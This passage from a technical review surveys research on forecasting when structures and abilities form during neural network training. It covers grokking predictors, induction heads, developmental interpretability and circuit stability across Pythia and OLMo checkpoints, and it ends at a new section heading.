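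Truong and colleagues also fit a formula that converts the distance from the threshold into the number of steps left before grokking. On runs left out of the fit, its average error was 3.2 per cent, but this was measured at the last step before grokking, when simply predicting that grokking was about to happen would have been almost exactly right. Over the whole wait, the formula explains about 54 per cent of the variance in the remaining time. Its 95 per cent interval is roughly 6,000 steps either way, compared with an average of 14,360 steps for a run to grok.

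A much simpler forecast, available before training begins, does surprisingly well here. In five further runs with the same settings, grokking came at steps 9,200, 11,300, 12,000, 12,300 and 26,500. Predicting each run from the median of the other four would have come within 8 per cent for three of the five. For the slowest run, the prediction would have been less than half the actual step, and a forecast from internals would be most useful for runs like this.

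A network can also reach low entropy without generalizing. In a network without attention, trained on addition modulo 41, entropy fell to 0.15, far below the supposed threshold, but test accuracy stayed near zero for 80,000 steps.

*At-Grok Is Not Converged* (Truong, July 2026) reports that a measurement taken at the moment of grokking often does not describe the finished network. It measures effective rank, which is roughly the number of directions that the input weights use. In simple networks without attention, effective rank at grokking was typically three to five times its final value, and the weights kept compressing for at least another 10,000 steps. In a transformer trained to convergence, it was about 1.3 to 1.5 times the final value. The paper does not test any of the early-warning forecasts.

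The design also affected how much of the compression had happened by the time of grokking. It was 87 per cent complete in one transformer, but only 25 per cent complete after Truong added layer normalisation, a standard component that rescales the activity inside the network. This suggests that the entropy threshold of 0.609 may just be the value spectral entropy has fallen to when one particular design groks. The evidence is indirect, because effective rank and spectral entropy are different quantities. On a different task, combining permutations of five objects, the average entropy at grokking was 0.655.

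The audit also makes its own mechanistic prediction, with thresholds that Truong did fix in advance. Truong tested whether layer normalisation postpones the compression by making the network insensitive to the scale of its inputs. If so, adding only layer normalisation's rescaling at the input should leave less than 40 per cent of the compression complete at grokking. The measured figure was 90 per cent, so Truong rejected the explanation. A forecast based on a plausible account of the mechanism was therefore wrong even in small, well-studied networks.

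### A law for the length of the wait

Another paper from the same group tries to calculate the delay from the weight norm. Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, reason that weight decay removes about the same fraction of the squared norm at every step, so the time it takes to get from a memorising solution to a generalising one should depend on the logarithm of the ratio between their norms:

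delay ≈ (1/γ) × ln(squared norm at memorisation / squared norm after grokking)

γ is the fraction removed per step. For plain gradient descent, γ is the learning rate times the strength of weight decay, so the formula gives an infinite delay without weight decay.

The law captures some differences between settings. Over the range of weight decay in which networks grokked reliably, stronger decay meant earlier grokking, roughly as predicted. Across seven moduli from 53 to 127, the predicted and measured delays correlated at 0.91. But these tests use the norm after grokking, which nobody can measure before the network groks. In the audit, the norm of some simple networks also roughly doubled well after grokking, so the result depends on when one measures it.

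The law also poorly predicts how the delay varies between individual runs. In ten runs with identical settings, the predicted delays averaged 1,251 steps and the measured ones 1,000, with a correlation of about 0.02. Its predictions are also poor when the task changes. With the paper's average norms and fitted rates, the formula gives a delay of about 1,820 steps for addition modulo 97 and about 2,050 for multiplication, but the networks took 950 and 3,320.

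Truong and colleagues also give a procedure for estimating the delay as soon as the network has memorised, with an average error of 34.6 per cent over 60 seeds. For settings already tried, earlier runs seem to be a better guide. In the ten identical runs, predicting each delay from the average of the other nine gives an average error of about 13 per cent.

### An alarm with a fixed threshold

*ILDR* (Golwala, 2026) did fix the threshold in advance. Its measure uses the activity in the network's last hidden layer, with test questions grouped by their correct answer. The measure is the squared distance between the centres of the groups divided by the spread within them, so it rises as the network starts to represent questions with the same answer similarly. The alarm goes off when this ratio exceeds 2.5 times its value at step 3,000. Golwala chose the threshold on one separate run and kept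 it for all the experiments. The concern raised in the audit about passing values matters less here, because the alarm compares each run with its own earlier value.

In eight runs of multiplication modulo 97, grokking occurred between steps 4,200 and 5,900, and the alarm always preceded it by 500 to 1,300 steps. In a single run on permutations of five objects, the alarm came 14,800 steps before grokking. The alarm doesn't indicate when grokking will happen, and the lead varies so much between tasks that it would be hard to use the alarm to predict the timing.

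It also needs test questions with known answers, and anyone who has those can watch the test accuracy directly. In five runs, the accuracy 200 steps after the alarm was 7, 32, 35, 37 and 99 per cent, compared with about 1 per cent for guessing. In most of these runs, test accuracy was therefore already well above chance by then. Golwala found that the alarm did better than the weight norm and a running average of the gradient, but did not compare it with the obvious alternative, an alarm triggered by the first clear rise in test accuracy.

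The alarm's lead disappeared when the networks trained on more of the data. With 40 per cent of the pairs, the alarm came 500 steps after grokking, and with 50 per cent they coincided. Golwala attributes this to the internal reorganisation and the rise in accuracy happening almost together when data is plentiful. But those networks grokked at steps 3,000 and 3,100, and the alarm uses step 3,000 as its baseline, so it had almost no chance to come first.

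Golwala also changed the training settings after the alarm went off. Cutting weight decay to a tenth delayed grokking from step 5,567 to step 16,267 on average. When Golwala cut the learning rate to a tenth, two of three runs had still not grokked by step 20,000. So even when the alarm correctly identifies the network's state, it predicts grokking only if training continues as before.

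## Induction heads and the timing of a new ability

Early in pretraining, ordinary language models also suddenly become much better at using the earlier part of a text to predict what comes next, which researchers call in-context learning. Induction heads, small components that continue a sequence "A B … A" with "B", form at about the same time. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) proposed in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* that these heads produce most of the new ability. The mechanism is simple and appears in models of very different sizes, so it is a good case for asking whether knowing a mechanism helps to predict when an ability will arrive.

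### How two attention layers copy a pattern

An attention layer contains several attention heads, which move information between the tokens of a text. For every token, a head computes a query, a key and a value, each of which is a list of numbers. It then takes the dot product of the current token's query with the key of each token so far. Tokens with higher dot products get larger weights. The head adds the weighted average of the values to the current token's representation.

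Suppose a text contains "Mrs Dursley" and later "Mrs" again. Two heads in different layers can together predict "Dursley":

1. In the first layer, a previous-token head gives almost all its weight to the token just before the current one. At "Dursley", it adds the information that the token before was "Mrs".
2. In the second layer, the induction head computes its keys from this added information. The key at "Dursley" now stands for "comes after Mrs", so it matches the query at the second "Mrs".
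3. The induction head copies the value at "Dursley", which raises the score of "Dursley" as the next token.

One standard layer is not enough, because the initial representation of "Dursley" has nothing that connects it with "Mrs". The procedure works for any pair of tokens, even random ones, so Olsson and colleagues identified induction heads by running models on repeated sequences of random tokens.

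### A jump early in training

Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning by subtracting a model's average loss on the 500th token of a text from its average loss on the 50th. In models with at least two layers, the difference was below 0.15 nats (a unit of loss) until about 2.5 billion tokens of training. It reached about 0.4 by 5 billion tokens and stayed there for the rest of training. A difference of 0.4 means the model typically gives the right token about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50. Induction heads formed during the same period, and the loss curve had a bump.

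The models got worse at some predictions. In the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter*, they became less able to predict "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier occurrences of "Mrs". An induction head would be expected to make this mistake.

Induction heads and in-context learning could still have appeared together by coincidence, so Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture. If the mechanism needs two layers only because the key has to carry information about the previous token, a one-layer model should acquire the ability once its keys can carry that information directly. They added one trainable number per head, which mixes each token's key with the key of the token before. One-layer models then developed in-context learning, and larger models developed it earlier than before. The researchers had used a mechanism to correctly predict the effect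 of a new design, but they had not predicted the future of a particular checkpoint.

In small attention-only models, switching off the induction heads removed almost all in-context learning. The evidence for large models is weaker, because Olsson and colleagues ran no ablations on them and had only about 15 checkpoints per run. They point out that around the time induction heads form, models may be learning to combine layers in general, which would produce induction heads and other useful mechanisms together.

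### Why the change is sudden

*What needs to go right for an induction head?* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2024) studies the jump in a small two-layer transformer. Each training sequence contained pictures of two handwritten characters, each followed by its label, and then a query picture of one of the two characters for the network to label. The labels changed from sequence to sequence, so the network could not memorise which label went with which character. For a long time it picked one of the two labels in the sequence at random and was right half the time. Then induction heads formed and accuracy rose to 99.99 per cent.

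The circuit needs three parts: the first-layer head that carries information forward by one position, the matching of query and key, and the copying of the label to the output. Singh and colleagues compare this to learning a product of three factors. Suppose the factors are single numbers a, b and c that all start at 0.1, their product should be 1, and the loss is ½(abc − 1)². The gradient for a is (abc − 1) × bc, or about −0.01. If b and c were already 1, it would be −0.9, ninety times as large. Each part therefore learns slowly until the others work, much like the weights of network C in the first section.

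Singh and colleagues tested this in the transformer by clamping parts of the circuit, which means replacing their activity throughout training with what a finished circuit would produce. When they clamped everything except the copying, the network learned to copy along a smooth curve with no plateau. When they clamped only the first-layer part, a jump remained, but it took about 75,000 iterations instead of 200,000. When they clamped both the first-layer part and the copying, leaving only the matching to learn, the curve was again much smoother.

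The three parts also explain why some datasets delay the jump. Adding more kinds of characters slowed the matching but not the copying, while adding more labels slowed the copying but not the matching. Since each part learns much faster alone, Singh and colleagues raise the possibility of studying the parts separately to predict how new data will affect the whole network, without waiting for the jump. This would work only for a circuit that researchers already understand, because they have to know what to clamp.

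Their experiments also bear on which components will carry out an ability. For each of the eight heads in the second layer, Singh and colleagues trained the network from the same starting weights with the other seven switched off. Every head could learn the task. Head 3 learned fastest, and it was also the first to form in the full network and became the strongest there. Head 1 formed second in the full network but was only the sixth fastest alone. Speed in the single-head runs would have predicted the leading head but not the next one.

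### Calculating the wait

*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) calculates how the wait depends on context length. Its network also receives a list of labelled items and has to give the label of a query item. The network is a two-layer transformer, simplified so that each layer's output is placed beside its input instead of added to it. If the items are vectors of length D, the network has 28D² weights, or 114,688 for D = 64.

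Muşat and colleagues proved that training keeps these weights in a 19-dimensional subspace, however large the network is. The proof relies on symmetry. If rotating all the item vectors leaves the distribution of the data unchanged, the average gradient can't favour any particular direction. Each block of weights must then be a combination of a few fixed patterns. The whole network has 19 of these patterns, and training can change only the multiplier on each.

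The proof needs three assumptions about training:

- All weights start at exactly zero.
- Every step uses the average gradient over all possible data instead of a sample.
- The distribution of the data stays the same when one rotates the items, the labels or the vectors that mark positions.

Real training violates the first two, but when Muşat and colleagues trained the network with ordinary stochastic gradient descent, which uses samples, the final weights still had the predicted structure.

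Only three of the 19 multipliers became large. One connects each label to the item before it, one matches the query with that item, and one sends the label to the output. Together they form an induction head. The head formed slightly sooner when the other 16 were held at zero. Experiments showed that three are enough, and the calculation of the wait assumes this. It also assumes infinitely small steps, weights starting at zero, input vectors of length one at right angles to each other, and a query that is always about the last pair in the list.

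Under these assumptions, the output step always develops first, then the matching, then the previous-token step. Untrained attention spreads its weight evenly, so with N pairs in the context, the right label makes up only about 1/N of what reaches the output. The output step therefore takes a time proportional to N. The matching is learned from a first-layer signal that is also diluted by a factor of about N, so its gradient is proportional to 1/N². The time until the whole induction head forms grows with N², so in long contexts, doubling the number of pairs makes this time about four times as long.

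One can make this forecast before training begins, but it gives only how the wait grows, not its length. The predicted order doesn't seem to hold for ordinary text. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-layer language model in which previous-token heads formed before induction heads. Information about the previous token presumably helps with many other predictions in ordinary text, so a previous-token head can lower the loss before any induction head exists.

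### A forecast without looking inside

For language models, a much simpler forecast of the timing does well. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, fitted a formula that uses only the batch size B (the number of passages per training update) and the context size C (the number of tokens in each passage):

updates until induction heads form ≈ 574,000 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62)

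With 16 passages of 1,024 tokens, this gives about 2,800 updates, or 46 million tokens. With 1,024 passages of 2,048 tokens, it gives only about 390 updates, but these contain 820 million tokens. Model size made no significant difference across the range from 50 million to 7 billion weights.

The predicted and observed numbers of tokens had a correlation of 0.986, but they would correlate strongly even if the formula predicted the number of updates badly, because both include the batch size multiplied by the context size, which ranged from about 500 to 2 million. The comparison also seems to use the same runs as the fit. Still, the timing hardly varied between three random seeds, so there is little variation left that examining the weights could explain.

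In this formula, doubling the context cuts the number of updates by about a third, while in the theory of Muşat and colleagues it quadruples the wait. The difference between the two tasks probably explains this. In the simplified task, the network gets one training signal per sequence, from the query, so a longer list only makes the right label harder to find. Ordinary text provides a training signal at every token, and a longer passage contains more tokens and more repeated pairs. Aoyama and colleagues give a similar explanation for a conflict between their results and those of another study of artificial data.

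The formula applies only if the data contain enough repetition. Models trained on passages of 16 tokens or fewer did not form induction heads. Neither did models trained on partly artificial texts where "B" followed a repeated "A" only 10 per cent of the time, no matter how often "A" was repeated.

Induction heads seem to depend on a steady accumulation of training rather than on what the model reads just before the jump. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) estimated which training samples contributed most to the heads and found that these samples were spread evenly over training. The heads continued to develop even when the researchers masked 95 per cent of the samples in the window where the jump occurs. A steady accumulation would explain why a formula based only on quantities works.

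The formula predicts when induction heads will form, but in-context learning may involve more than these heads. Aoyama and colleagues cite Yin and Steinhardt (2025), who found that models use a different set of heads to learn a task from worked examples in the prompt.

### The hope of detecting transitions

Researchers have to fit such a formula separately for each ability, using earlier runs in which the ability appeared. Developmental interpretability, a research programme, has a more general aim. In *Towards Developmental Interpretability*, Hoogland, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues (2023) proposed understanding networks through the transitions in which their internal structure forms. They hope to detect when each transition happens during training and which weights it involves. Ideally, developers could then prevent a dangerous structure from forming, or stop the training.

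The post also lists ways the programme could fail. Most important structures might form gradually. Transitions might be so frequent that nobody can sort them, or so large that each involves most of the network. The structures might also be too isolated from one another to provide an understanding of the whole model.

In the comments, johnswentworth argued that transitions deserve particular attention because people can extrapolate from a model's behaviour between them, but this suddenly fails at a transition. Mikhail Samin asked whether one could look at a network before it groks and see the algorithm it will later use. Samin suspected that an algorithm starts to form faintly long before it improves performance, so a method that detects only the transition would miss most of the process.

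Daniel Murfet, a co-author, replied that performance lags behind a transition, and that in toy models their measurements had shown transitions under way earlier than performance did. He did not know whether this was early enough to catch a structure as it starts to form. Hoogland and colleagues were therefore offering earlier detection, which is useful but less than Samin asked for.

### Two ways to measure structure

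The programme's main measurement is the local learning coefficient, which comes from a branch of statistics called singular learning theory. The weight settings near the current one whose loss is within a small amount ε of the current loss fill some volume. The coefficient is the number of times this volume halves when ε is halved, in the limit of very small ε. It is low when many different changes to the weights have little effect on the loss.

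When two weights must each take an exact value, the good settings typically fill a small ellipse. Halving ε halves its area, so the coefficient is 1. In the two-weight network from the first section, with target y = x, only the product w₁w₂ matters, so the good settings form a thin band along the curve w₁w₂ = 1. Halving ε divides the band's width by √2, so the coefficient is ½, the same as for a network with a single weight.

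Nobody can compute this volume for a large network, so researchers estimate it by nudging the weights at random many times and recording how much the loss rises. Wang and colleagues did this for individual attention heads in their two-layer language model. The coefficients of heads with the same function followed similar curves through training. Induction heads ended with lower coefficients than heads that had memorised many common token combinations. The method assumes that the weights are at a minimum of the loss, which is unlikely midway through training. Wang and colleagues trust the ranking of their estimates more than the values.

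A susceptibility measures how one part of a network would respond if a particular token in a particular context counted slightly more in training. Researchers estimate it from the same kind of random nudges, by checking whether a head's effect on the overall loss varies with the loss on that token. In *Towards Spectroscopy*, Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) compare this to shining light on a material to see which frequencies it absorbs. In Pythia-14M, a language model with 14 million weights, they found 510 groups of tokens with similar susceptibilities, such as variable names in mathematics.

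Susceptibilities do not seem to meet Samin's challenge. In the theory of Gordon and colleagues, a model's response to a pattern is close to zero until the model has developed some structure for it. They cite *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025), which found that the responses were small at the start of training and then grew quickly. Susceptibilities can therefore help researchers follow a structure as it grows, but they are unlikely to reveal one that has not begun to form.

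### Choosing data to change what forms

In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) used susceptibilities to steer training. For small changes, the change in a network's structure is approximately the table of susceptibilities multiplied by the change in the data. They chose the structural change they wanted and solved for the smallest change in the data that should produce it.

Wang and Murfet first tried this on the induction circuit of a language model with 3 million weights. The calculation picked out tokens that mostly belonged to repeated sequences. They then trained new models in which the most relevant of these tokens counted zero, one, two or four times as much as usual, with four models for each setting. Induction heads hardly formed when the tokens counted for nothing, and they formed earlier and became stronger when the tokens counted two or four times as much. The normal models usually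 had one induction head and sometimes two, while the models with fourfold weighting often had three. Removing the repeated sequences also changed the models' responses to numbers and parts of words.

These results agree with the theory, but the susceptibilities came from a model that already had the circuit. Anyone who knows what an induction head does could also have guessed that removing repetition would suppress it.

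In the other experiment, which has a less obvious answer, small transformers learned to judge whether a string of brackets is correctly nested. The training data left out strings such as "))((", which have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets in the wrong order. A network could therefore get every training example right either by checking the nesting or just by counting brackets. The left-out strings show which method it learned, because only a network that counts accepts them.

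The theory predicts that, among solutions with equal loss, training favours the one with the lower local learning coefficient. Wang and Murfet used 30 trained networks to find strings that should raise the coefficient of one solution more than that of the other. They added more strings of each kind to the training data and trained 100 new networks on each version:

| Training data | Average accuracy on the left-out strings |
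|---|---|
| Original | 31.0% |
| More strings that are correctly nested except for two extra closing brackets at the end | 0.4% |
| More strings with almost equal counts but mostly in the wrong order | 49.7% |

Wang and Murfet expected the "almost nested" strings to favour counting, although it would have been easy to guess the opposite, and all 100 networks learned to count. They also expected the "almost equal" strings to favour nesting by raising the coefficient of the counting solution. These strings did favour nesting, but the coefficients of both solutions fell, and that of the nesting solution fell more.

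Wang and Murfet predicted the direction of both shifts before they retrained the networks, so these count as forecasts. They forecast the share of networks that would learn each method, not what any single network would do. They also needed finished networks of both kinds to calculate which strings to add. As with ungrokking, anyone who thought to try it would have got the same answer from a pilot run. The theory also has a gap, which Vanessa Kosoy pointed out in a review of the programme's founding post. Its results concern an ideal Bayesian learner, and nobody has shown in general that gradient descent behaves like one.

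### An ability that fades

In 2023, Singh and colleagues reported that in-context learning can disappear again if training continues long enough. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025) reproduced this in a two-layer transformer. The task was like the one with handwritten characters, but with 12,800 kinds of character, each with the same label throughout training, so the network could either read the label from the sequence or memorise it.

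To find out which it did, they swapped the two labels in test sequences. Early in training, the network gave the swapped label, as an induction circuit would. Between about 3 million and 20 million training sequences, its answers gradually shifted to the label from training. The final network used both memory and copying. It needed that label to appear somewhere in the sequence and copied it from there, regardless of which picture it was next to.

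The induction heads in the second layer stayed almost the same through this change. The first-layer heads switched from passing on information about the previous token to passing on information about the current one. When Singh and colleagues froze the first layer at a given checkpoint, the network's behaviour stopped changing.

Singh and colleagues explain the rise and fall of in-context learning with a small mathematical model in which two strategies share some components and compete for others. In-context learning forms faster, but the later strategy reaches a slightly lower loss and eventually replaces it. According to the model, in-context learning should last if it works equally well in the long run. It probably did worse because it had to match two different drawings of the same character, while the later strategy matched each drawing to a fixed label. They therefore made the query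 drawing identical to one in the sequence. In-context learning then persisted, and it also showed no sign of fading in a 12-layer transformer.

The network's state also affected whether in-context learning could appear. Singh and colleagues trained a network on sequences that only the later strategy could solve, then switched to the usual data from various checkpoints. In-context learning appeared for a while when they started from early checkpoints, but never when they started from checkpoints where that strategy had fully formed.

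At the circuit's peak, its induction heads gave no sign that it would fade. Singh and colleagues could replace the second layer of any checkpoint after the initial jump with that of the final network, and the checkpoint's behaviour hardly changed. The network's behaviour did contain a sign, because the later strategy was already growing while in-context learning still dominated. A test with the right label in the sequence but no matching picture would have revealed this, though only to someone who already suspected that such a strategy existed. Even then, the test would not have shown which strategy would come to dominate, because that depended on whether the drawings in the later training data were identical or merely similar.

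## Circuits followed through the pretraining of language models

The small transformers in the previous section could lose in-context learning after mastering it, so a correct description of a circuit can become wrong as training continues. Studies of finished models can't show how often this happens. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) traced circuits through the saved checkpoints of Pythia, a family of open language models, using models with 70 million to 2.8 billion weights. Each Pythia model has 154 checkpoints from a training run of about 300 billion tokens, with roughly 2.1 million tokens per step.

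### An algorithm that outlasts its parts

The task they examined most closely is to complete "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". To find the circuit, they replaced the activity of everything outside a candidate set of connections with activity from a sentence where Mary gives the drink, which pushes the model towards "John". The circuit is the smallest set they found that kept at least 80 per cent of the model's performance. Testing every connection separately would have taken too long, so they used gradients to estimate which ones mattered.

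In the finished models, the circuit has three steps:

1. Induction heads, and in the larger models also heads that detect duplicate tokens, register that "John" has occurred twice.
2. A second group of heads uses this to steer later heads away from "John".
3. Name-mover heads copy the other name, "Mary", to the output, while copy-suppression heads lower the score of the repeated one.

Tigges and colleagues then measured how much each step mattered at earlier checkpoints. They divided the effect of ablating the heads responsible for a step by the effect of ablating everything that could have fed into the same place. Once the circuit had formed, the heads in the last step accounted for more than 70 per cent of the effect, and the heads in each earlier step generally accounted for more than half. These shares never shifted dramatically in any of the models, which ranged from 160 million to 2.8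 billion weights.

The individual heads were much less constant. In the 160-million-weight model, head 6 of layer 4 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly lost that function at 30 billion. The model's main successor head, which raises the score of "Friday" after "Thursday", lost its function near the end of training, just as a head in another layer took it up. Performance stayed about the same, and Tigges and colleagues don't know how the model compensates for such losses. A description of the circuit that named head 6 would have been wrong for the last 90 per cent of training, even though the three steps stayed the same.

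Larger models swapped their components less often. But the circuit for choosing between "he" and "she" changed considerably even late in training.

The abilities also appeared at similar times across model sizes. Name-mover heads appeared after 2 to 8 billion tokens, during or just before the rise in performance. Above a certain size, larger models learned no sooner, and on the John and Mary task the models with 6.9 and 12 billion weights learned about as slowly as the one with 160 million. For abilities like these, a pilot run with a small model would predict the timing quite well without any study of the model's internals. However, all Pythia models train on the same data, so the shared timing may reflect how often each skill is needed in that data.

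Tigges and colleagues found evidence for a stable algorithm by working out the circuit at the end of training and then checking whether earlier checkpoints used it. Someone forecasting at 10 billion tokens would have had to identify the algorithm from that checkpoint alone. The stable scores suggest that this could have worked for the tasks studied, but those were simple enough for small models. Tigges and colleagues think it very possible that harder tasks, which allow more solutions, will show different trends.

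### A longer run, with different data at the end

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, include a much longer run. They examine ten checkpoints of OLMo-2-1B, an open model with about a billion weights, spanning roughly 4 trillion tokens. Eight come from the main stage of training and two from annealing, a short final stage of about 51 billion tokens in which the developers use curated data and lower the learning rate.

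Li and Subramani find a separate circuit for each example of a task by taking, say, the 10 per cent of components with the highest estimated importance. The task circuit consists of the components that recur in most of these examples, and for OLMo they required 95 per cent. They then compute two measures:

reuse = average share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task circuit

necessity = (accuracy after removing a random set − accuracy after removing the task circuit) / accuracy of the intact model

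The random set has the same size and mix of components as the task circuit. If the intact model scores 80 per cent, and its score falls to 60 per cent without the random set and to 20 per cent without the task circuit, necessity is (60 − 20)/80, or 50 per cent. Reuse compares examples at one checkpoint, so it measures how well a single circuit describes the task then. It doesn't show whether the same heads are still in the circuit at later checkpoints.

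In the first 32 billion tokens, reuse was between 44 and 67 per cent, depending on the task. Most of the decline came between 76 and 399 billion tokens. For the rest of the main stage, reuse was 19 to 26 per cent on the John and Mary task and 19 per cent or less on the others. So with more training, a single circuit covered less of what the model used on any particular example. Early on, when reuse was high, accuracy on most of the tasks was still near chance, so the shared components can't have been a circuit for solving those tasks.

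Annealing used only about 1 per cent of the training tokens but changed the model a great deal. Accuracy rose from 2 to 37 per cent on addition, from 27 to 60 per cent on easy science questions, and from 38 to 98 per cent on a multiple-choice task about colours. Li and Subramani think this is probably because the curated data resemble such tasks. Anyone extrapolating from accuracy or circuits in the main stage would have missed these gains without knowing what data were coming.

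On the John and Mary task, a circuit built from the top 30 per cent of components had a necessity of 50 to 70 per cent from 9 billion tokens until the end of the main stage, and 9 to 13 per cent after annealing. The model may have changed its method, or the task circuit may have become smaller. Reuse on the task had also fallen to 7 per cent, and when fewer components pass the 95 per cent test, the task circuit shrinks, so removing it may do less damage even if the method is the same. Necessity is also hard to measure in this model because it has only 272 components, and removing even a few at random does considerable damage.

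Li and Subramani used the same method as Tigges and colleagues to find circuits in five finished models. Ablating a task's own circuit of heads and neuron blocks reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's circuit, so many of the components were apparently not specific to the task. Circuits made of individual neurons were far more specific, with a gap of 29.4 points, but they hardly recurred between examples of the same task. A list of components could therefore stay the same throughout training without describing how the model does the task. This is less of a concern for the three-step account of the John and Mary task, because Tigges and colleagues tested what each group of heads does.

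### Neurons that come and go

Some components have a clear function early in training and then lose it. In *Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models*, Quirke, Heindrich and colleagues (2023) searched the 70-million-weight Pythia model for neurons that distinguish German text from English. They found 229 that did this well at some point in training. Most learned to do it around checkpoint 10 and had lost the ability by checkpoint 15. Ablating them usually had no noticeable effect on the model's predictions.

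One neuron could already detect German reliably at checkpoint 13 but became important only later. Ablating it raised the loss on German text by only 0.4 per cent at checkpoint 20, but by over 10 per cent at checkpoint 100. The model had learned many common three-token German sequences around checkpoint 10 without using this neuron. Later, the neurons that continue these sequences gradually came to depend on it, so that they act only when the text is German.

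The model's predictions of these sequences hardly improved while the new circuit formed, so its behaviour gave little sign of the change. Examining the model's internals early on would also have been misleading. At checkpoint 10, a probe would have found many German detectors, most of them about to disappear. At checkpoint 20, ablating the one that later became important would have had little effect. Quirke and colleagues chose sequences for which this neuron matters in the finished model, so it is unclear how common such late connections are.

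### Following features with a crosscoder

Features that are directions across many neurons are harder to track through training than single neurons. Researchers can find these directions with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to express a model's activity as a sum of a few directions from a long list. But if they train one at each checkpoint, they get a separate list each time and don't know which entries match across lists.

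A crosscoder learns one list for several checkpoints together. It reads the activity that the same text produces at each of them and computes a single set of feature strengths, f₁, f₂ and so on. Every feature also has its own direction d at each checkpoint c, and the crosscoder learns to make

activity at checkpoint c ≈ f₁ × d₁(c) + f₂ × d₂(c) + …

with as few active features as possible. The penalty for using a feature grows with the length of its d, so d shrinks towards zero at checkpoints where the feature isn't useful. The length of d then shows how strongly the feature is present at a checkpoint, and its direction shows how the model represents it there.

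*Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (Ge, Shu and colleagues, 2025) applied this to 32 checkpoints of two Pythia models, with 160 million and 6.9 billion weights. Most features began to form around step 1,000, or about 2 billion tokens. Before that, the models were mostly learning how often each token occurs and which tokens tend to follow one another.

Directions from before and after step 1,000 were almost at right angles, so a probe fitted before that point would be nearly useless after it. Later the directions turned much more slowly, and the final ones still clearly resembled those from just after step 1,000.

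Features also tended to last. Most were present in more than 60 per cent of the checkpoints. A feature that formed at step 1,000 and lasted to the end would be present in only 66 per cent, because 11 of the 32 checkpoints come from before that step.

It was harder to predict when a given feature would form. A language model rated 100 features for complexity. The more complex ones tended to peak later, but the correlation was only 0.31, so complexity accounts for about a tenth of the variation in timing.

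Ge and colleagues also studied how the smaller model chooses the verb in sentences such as "The teachers near the desk are". Features for plural nouns appeared first, then one that marks phrases such as "near the desk", then others that mark where such phrases end. The phrase features alternated in which had the largest effect on the answer. So although most features persisted, the ones that mattered most for a task could change.

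Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, found similar changes after performance had levelled off. They trained crosscoders on sets of three checkpoints from models with about a billion weights. For each feature, they estimated how much removing it would harm the model's grammar at each checkpoint, then divided each estimate by the sum of all three. A feature that matters equally at all three checkpoints scores a third at each, and one that matters at only one checkpoint scores 1 there.

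In Pythia, accuracy on matching verbs to subjects rose from about 50 per cent to over 90 between 128 million and 4 billion tokens, then stayed level until 286 billion. Many of the most important features mattered at both 4 billion and 286 billion tokens, but many others mattered almost entirely at one, such as a detector of compound nouns in scientific writing, which scored 1.00 at 4 billion, and a detector of prepositions, which scored 0.99 at 286 billion. In BLOOM, a multilingual model, performance was similar at 55 and 341 billion tokens, but languages such as French and Spanish shared significantly more of their important features at 341 billion. Bayazit and colleagues caution that their gradient-based estimates of importance don't guarantee that a feature causes the behaviour, and that naming features is partly subjective.

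None of this work yet forecasts what a model will learn. A crosscoder has to be trained on the later checkpoints before it can list the features that form in them. It can show that a feature in the finished model was already weakly present at an earlier checkpoint, but someone working at that checkpoint would not have known which weak features would grow stronger.

### How much a checkpoint has already settled

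No method can predict from a checkpoint what later chance events will decide. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, devised a test of how much chance can still change, which the first section mentioned briefly. It works as follows:

1. Train a network for k steps and make two copies.
2. Train both copies to the end on the same dataset, but in different random orders and, where training randomly alters the images, with different alterations.
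3. Mix the two sets of final weights in various proportions, from all of one to all of the other, and measure the error of each mixture.
4. Subtract the average error of the two trained copies from the highest error along the way.

If the difference is below 2 percentage points, Frankle and colleagues call the network stable from step k. Both copies have then ended up in the same low-error region, with no barrier on the straight line between them.

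The two-weight network from the first section shows what a barrier is. The weights (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both compute y = x, but halfway between them is (0, 0), which always outputs zero. If the training examples are noisy, a network that starts very close to (0, 0) may end up on either side, depending on which examples come first. A network that has already reached (0.5, 0.5) will almost certainly stay on the positive side.

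Frankle and colleagues tested image classifiers. A small network for recognising handwritten digits was stable from the start. For the larger networks, copies made at the start ended so far apart that the error between them rose to the level of random guessing, but all of these networks became stable fairly early in training. On small images, this took 1.5 per cent of training for VGG-16 and 3 per cent for ResNet-20. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, it took 16 per cent for Inception-v3 and 20 per cent for ResNet-50. Copies made later also have less time to drift apart, so the researchers repeated the test on VGG-16 and ResNet-20 with a full-length run for every copy. The results were the same.

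This is encouraging for forecasting, since it suggests that much of the outcome is settled before most of the training has happened. However, the test compares weights, and (1, 1) and (−1, −1) have a barrier between them even though they behave identically. It also keeps the dataset the same, so a stable network could still develop quite differently on new data, as OLMo did during annealing. And the test requires training both copies to the end, so it can show that the outcome is settled but can't be used to predict it.

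The same paper shows that an early checkpoint already contains a small part that can learn the whole task. This part is hard to recognise at the time, and Frankle and colleagues found it by checking which weights were large at the end of training. They trained VGG-16, deleted all but the largest 1.5 per cent of its weights, reset the remaining weights to their starting values and trained only those. This small network reached 90.9 per cent accuracy, compared with 93.7 for the full one. When they instead reset the remaining weights to their values from slightly later in training, once the small network had become stable, it matched the full network. *Model Merging* (2026), an account of this work, adds that solutions with no barrier between them share the same trainable part.

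### Language models from different seeds

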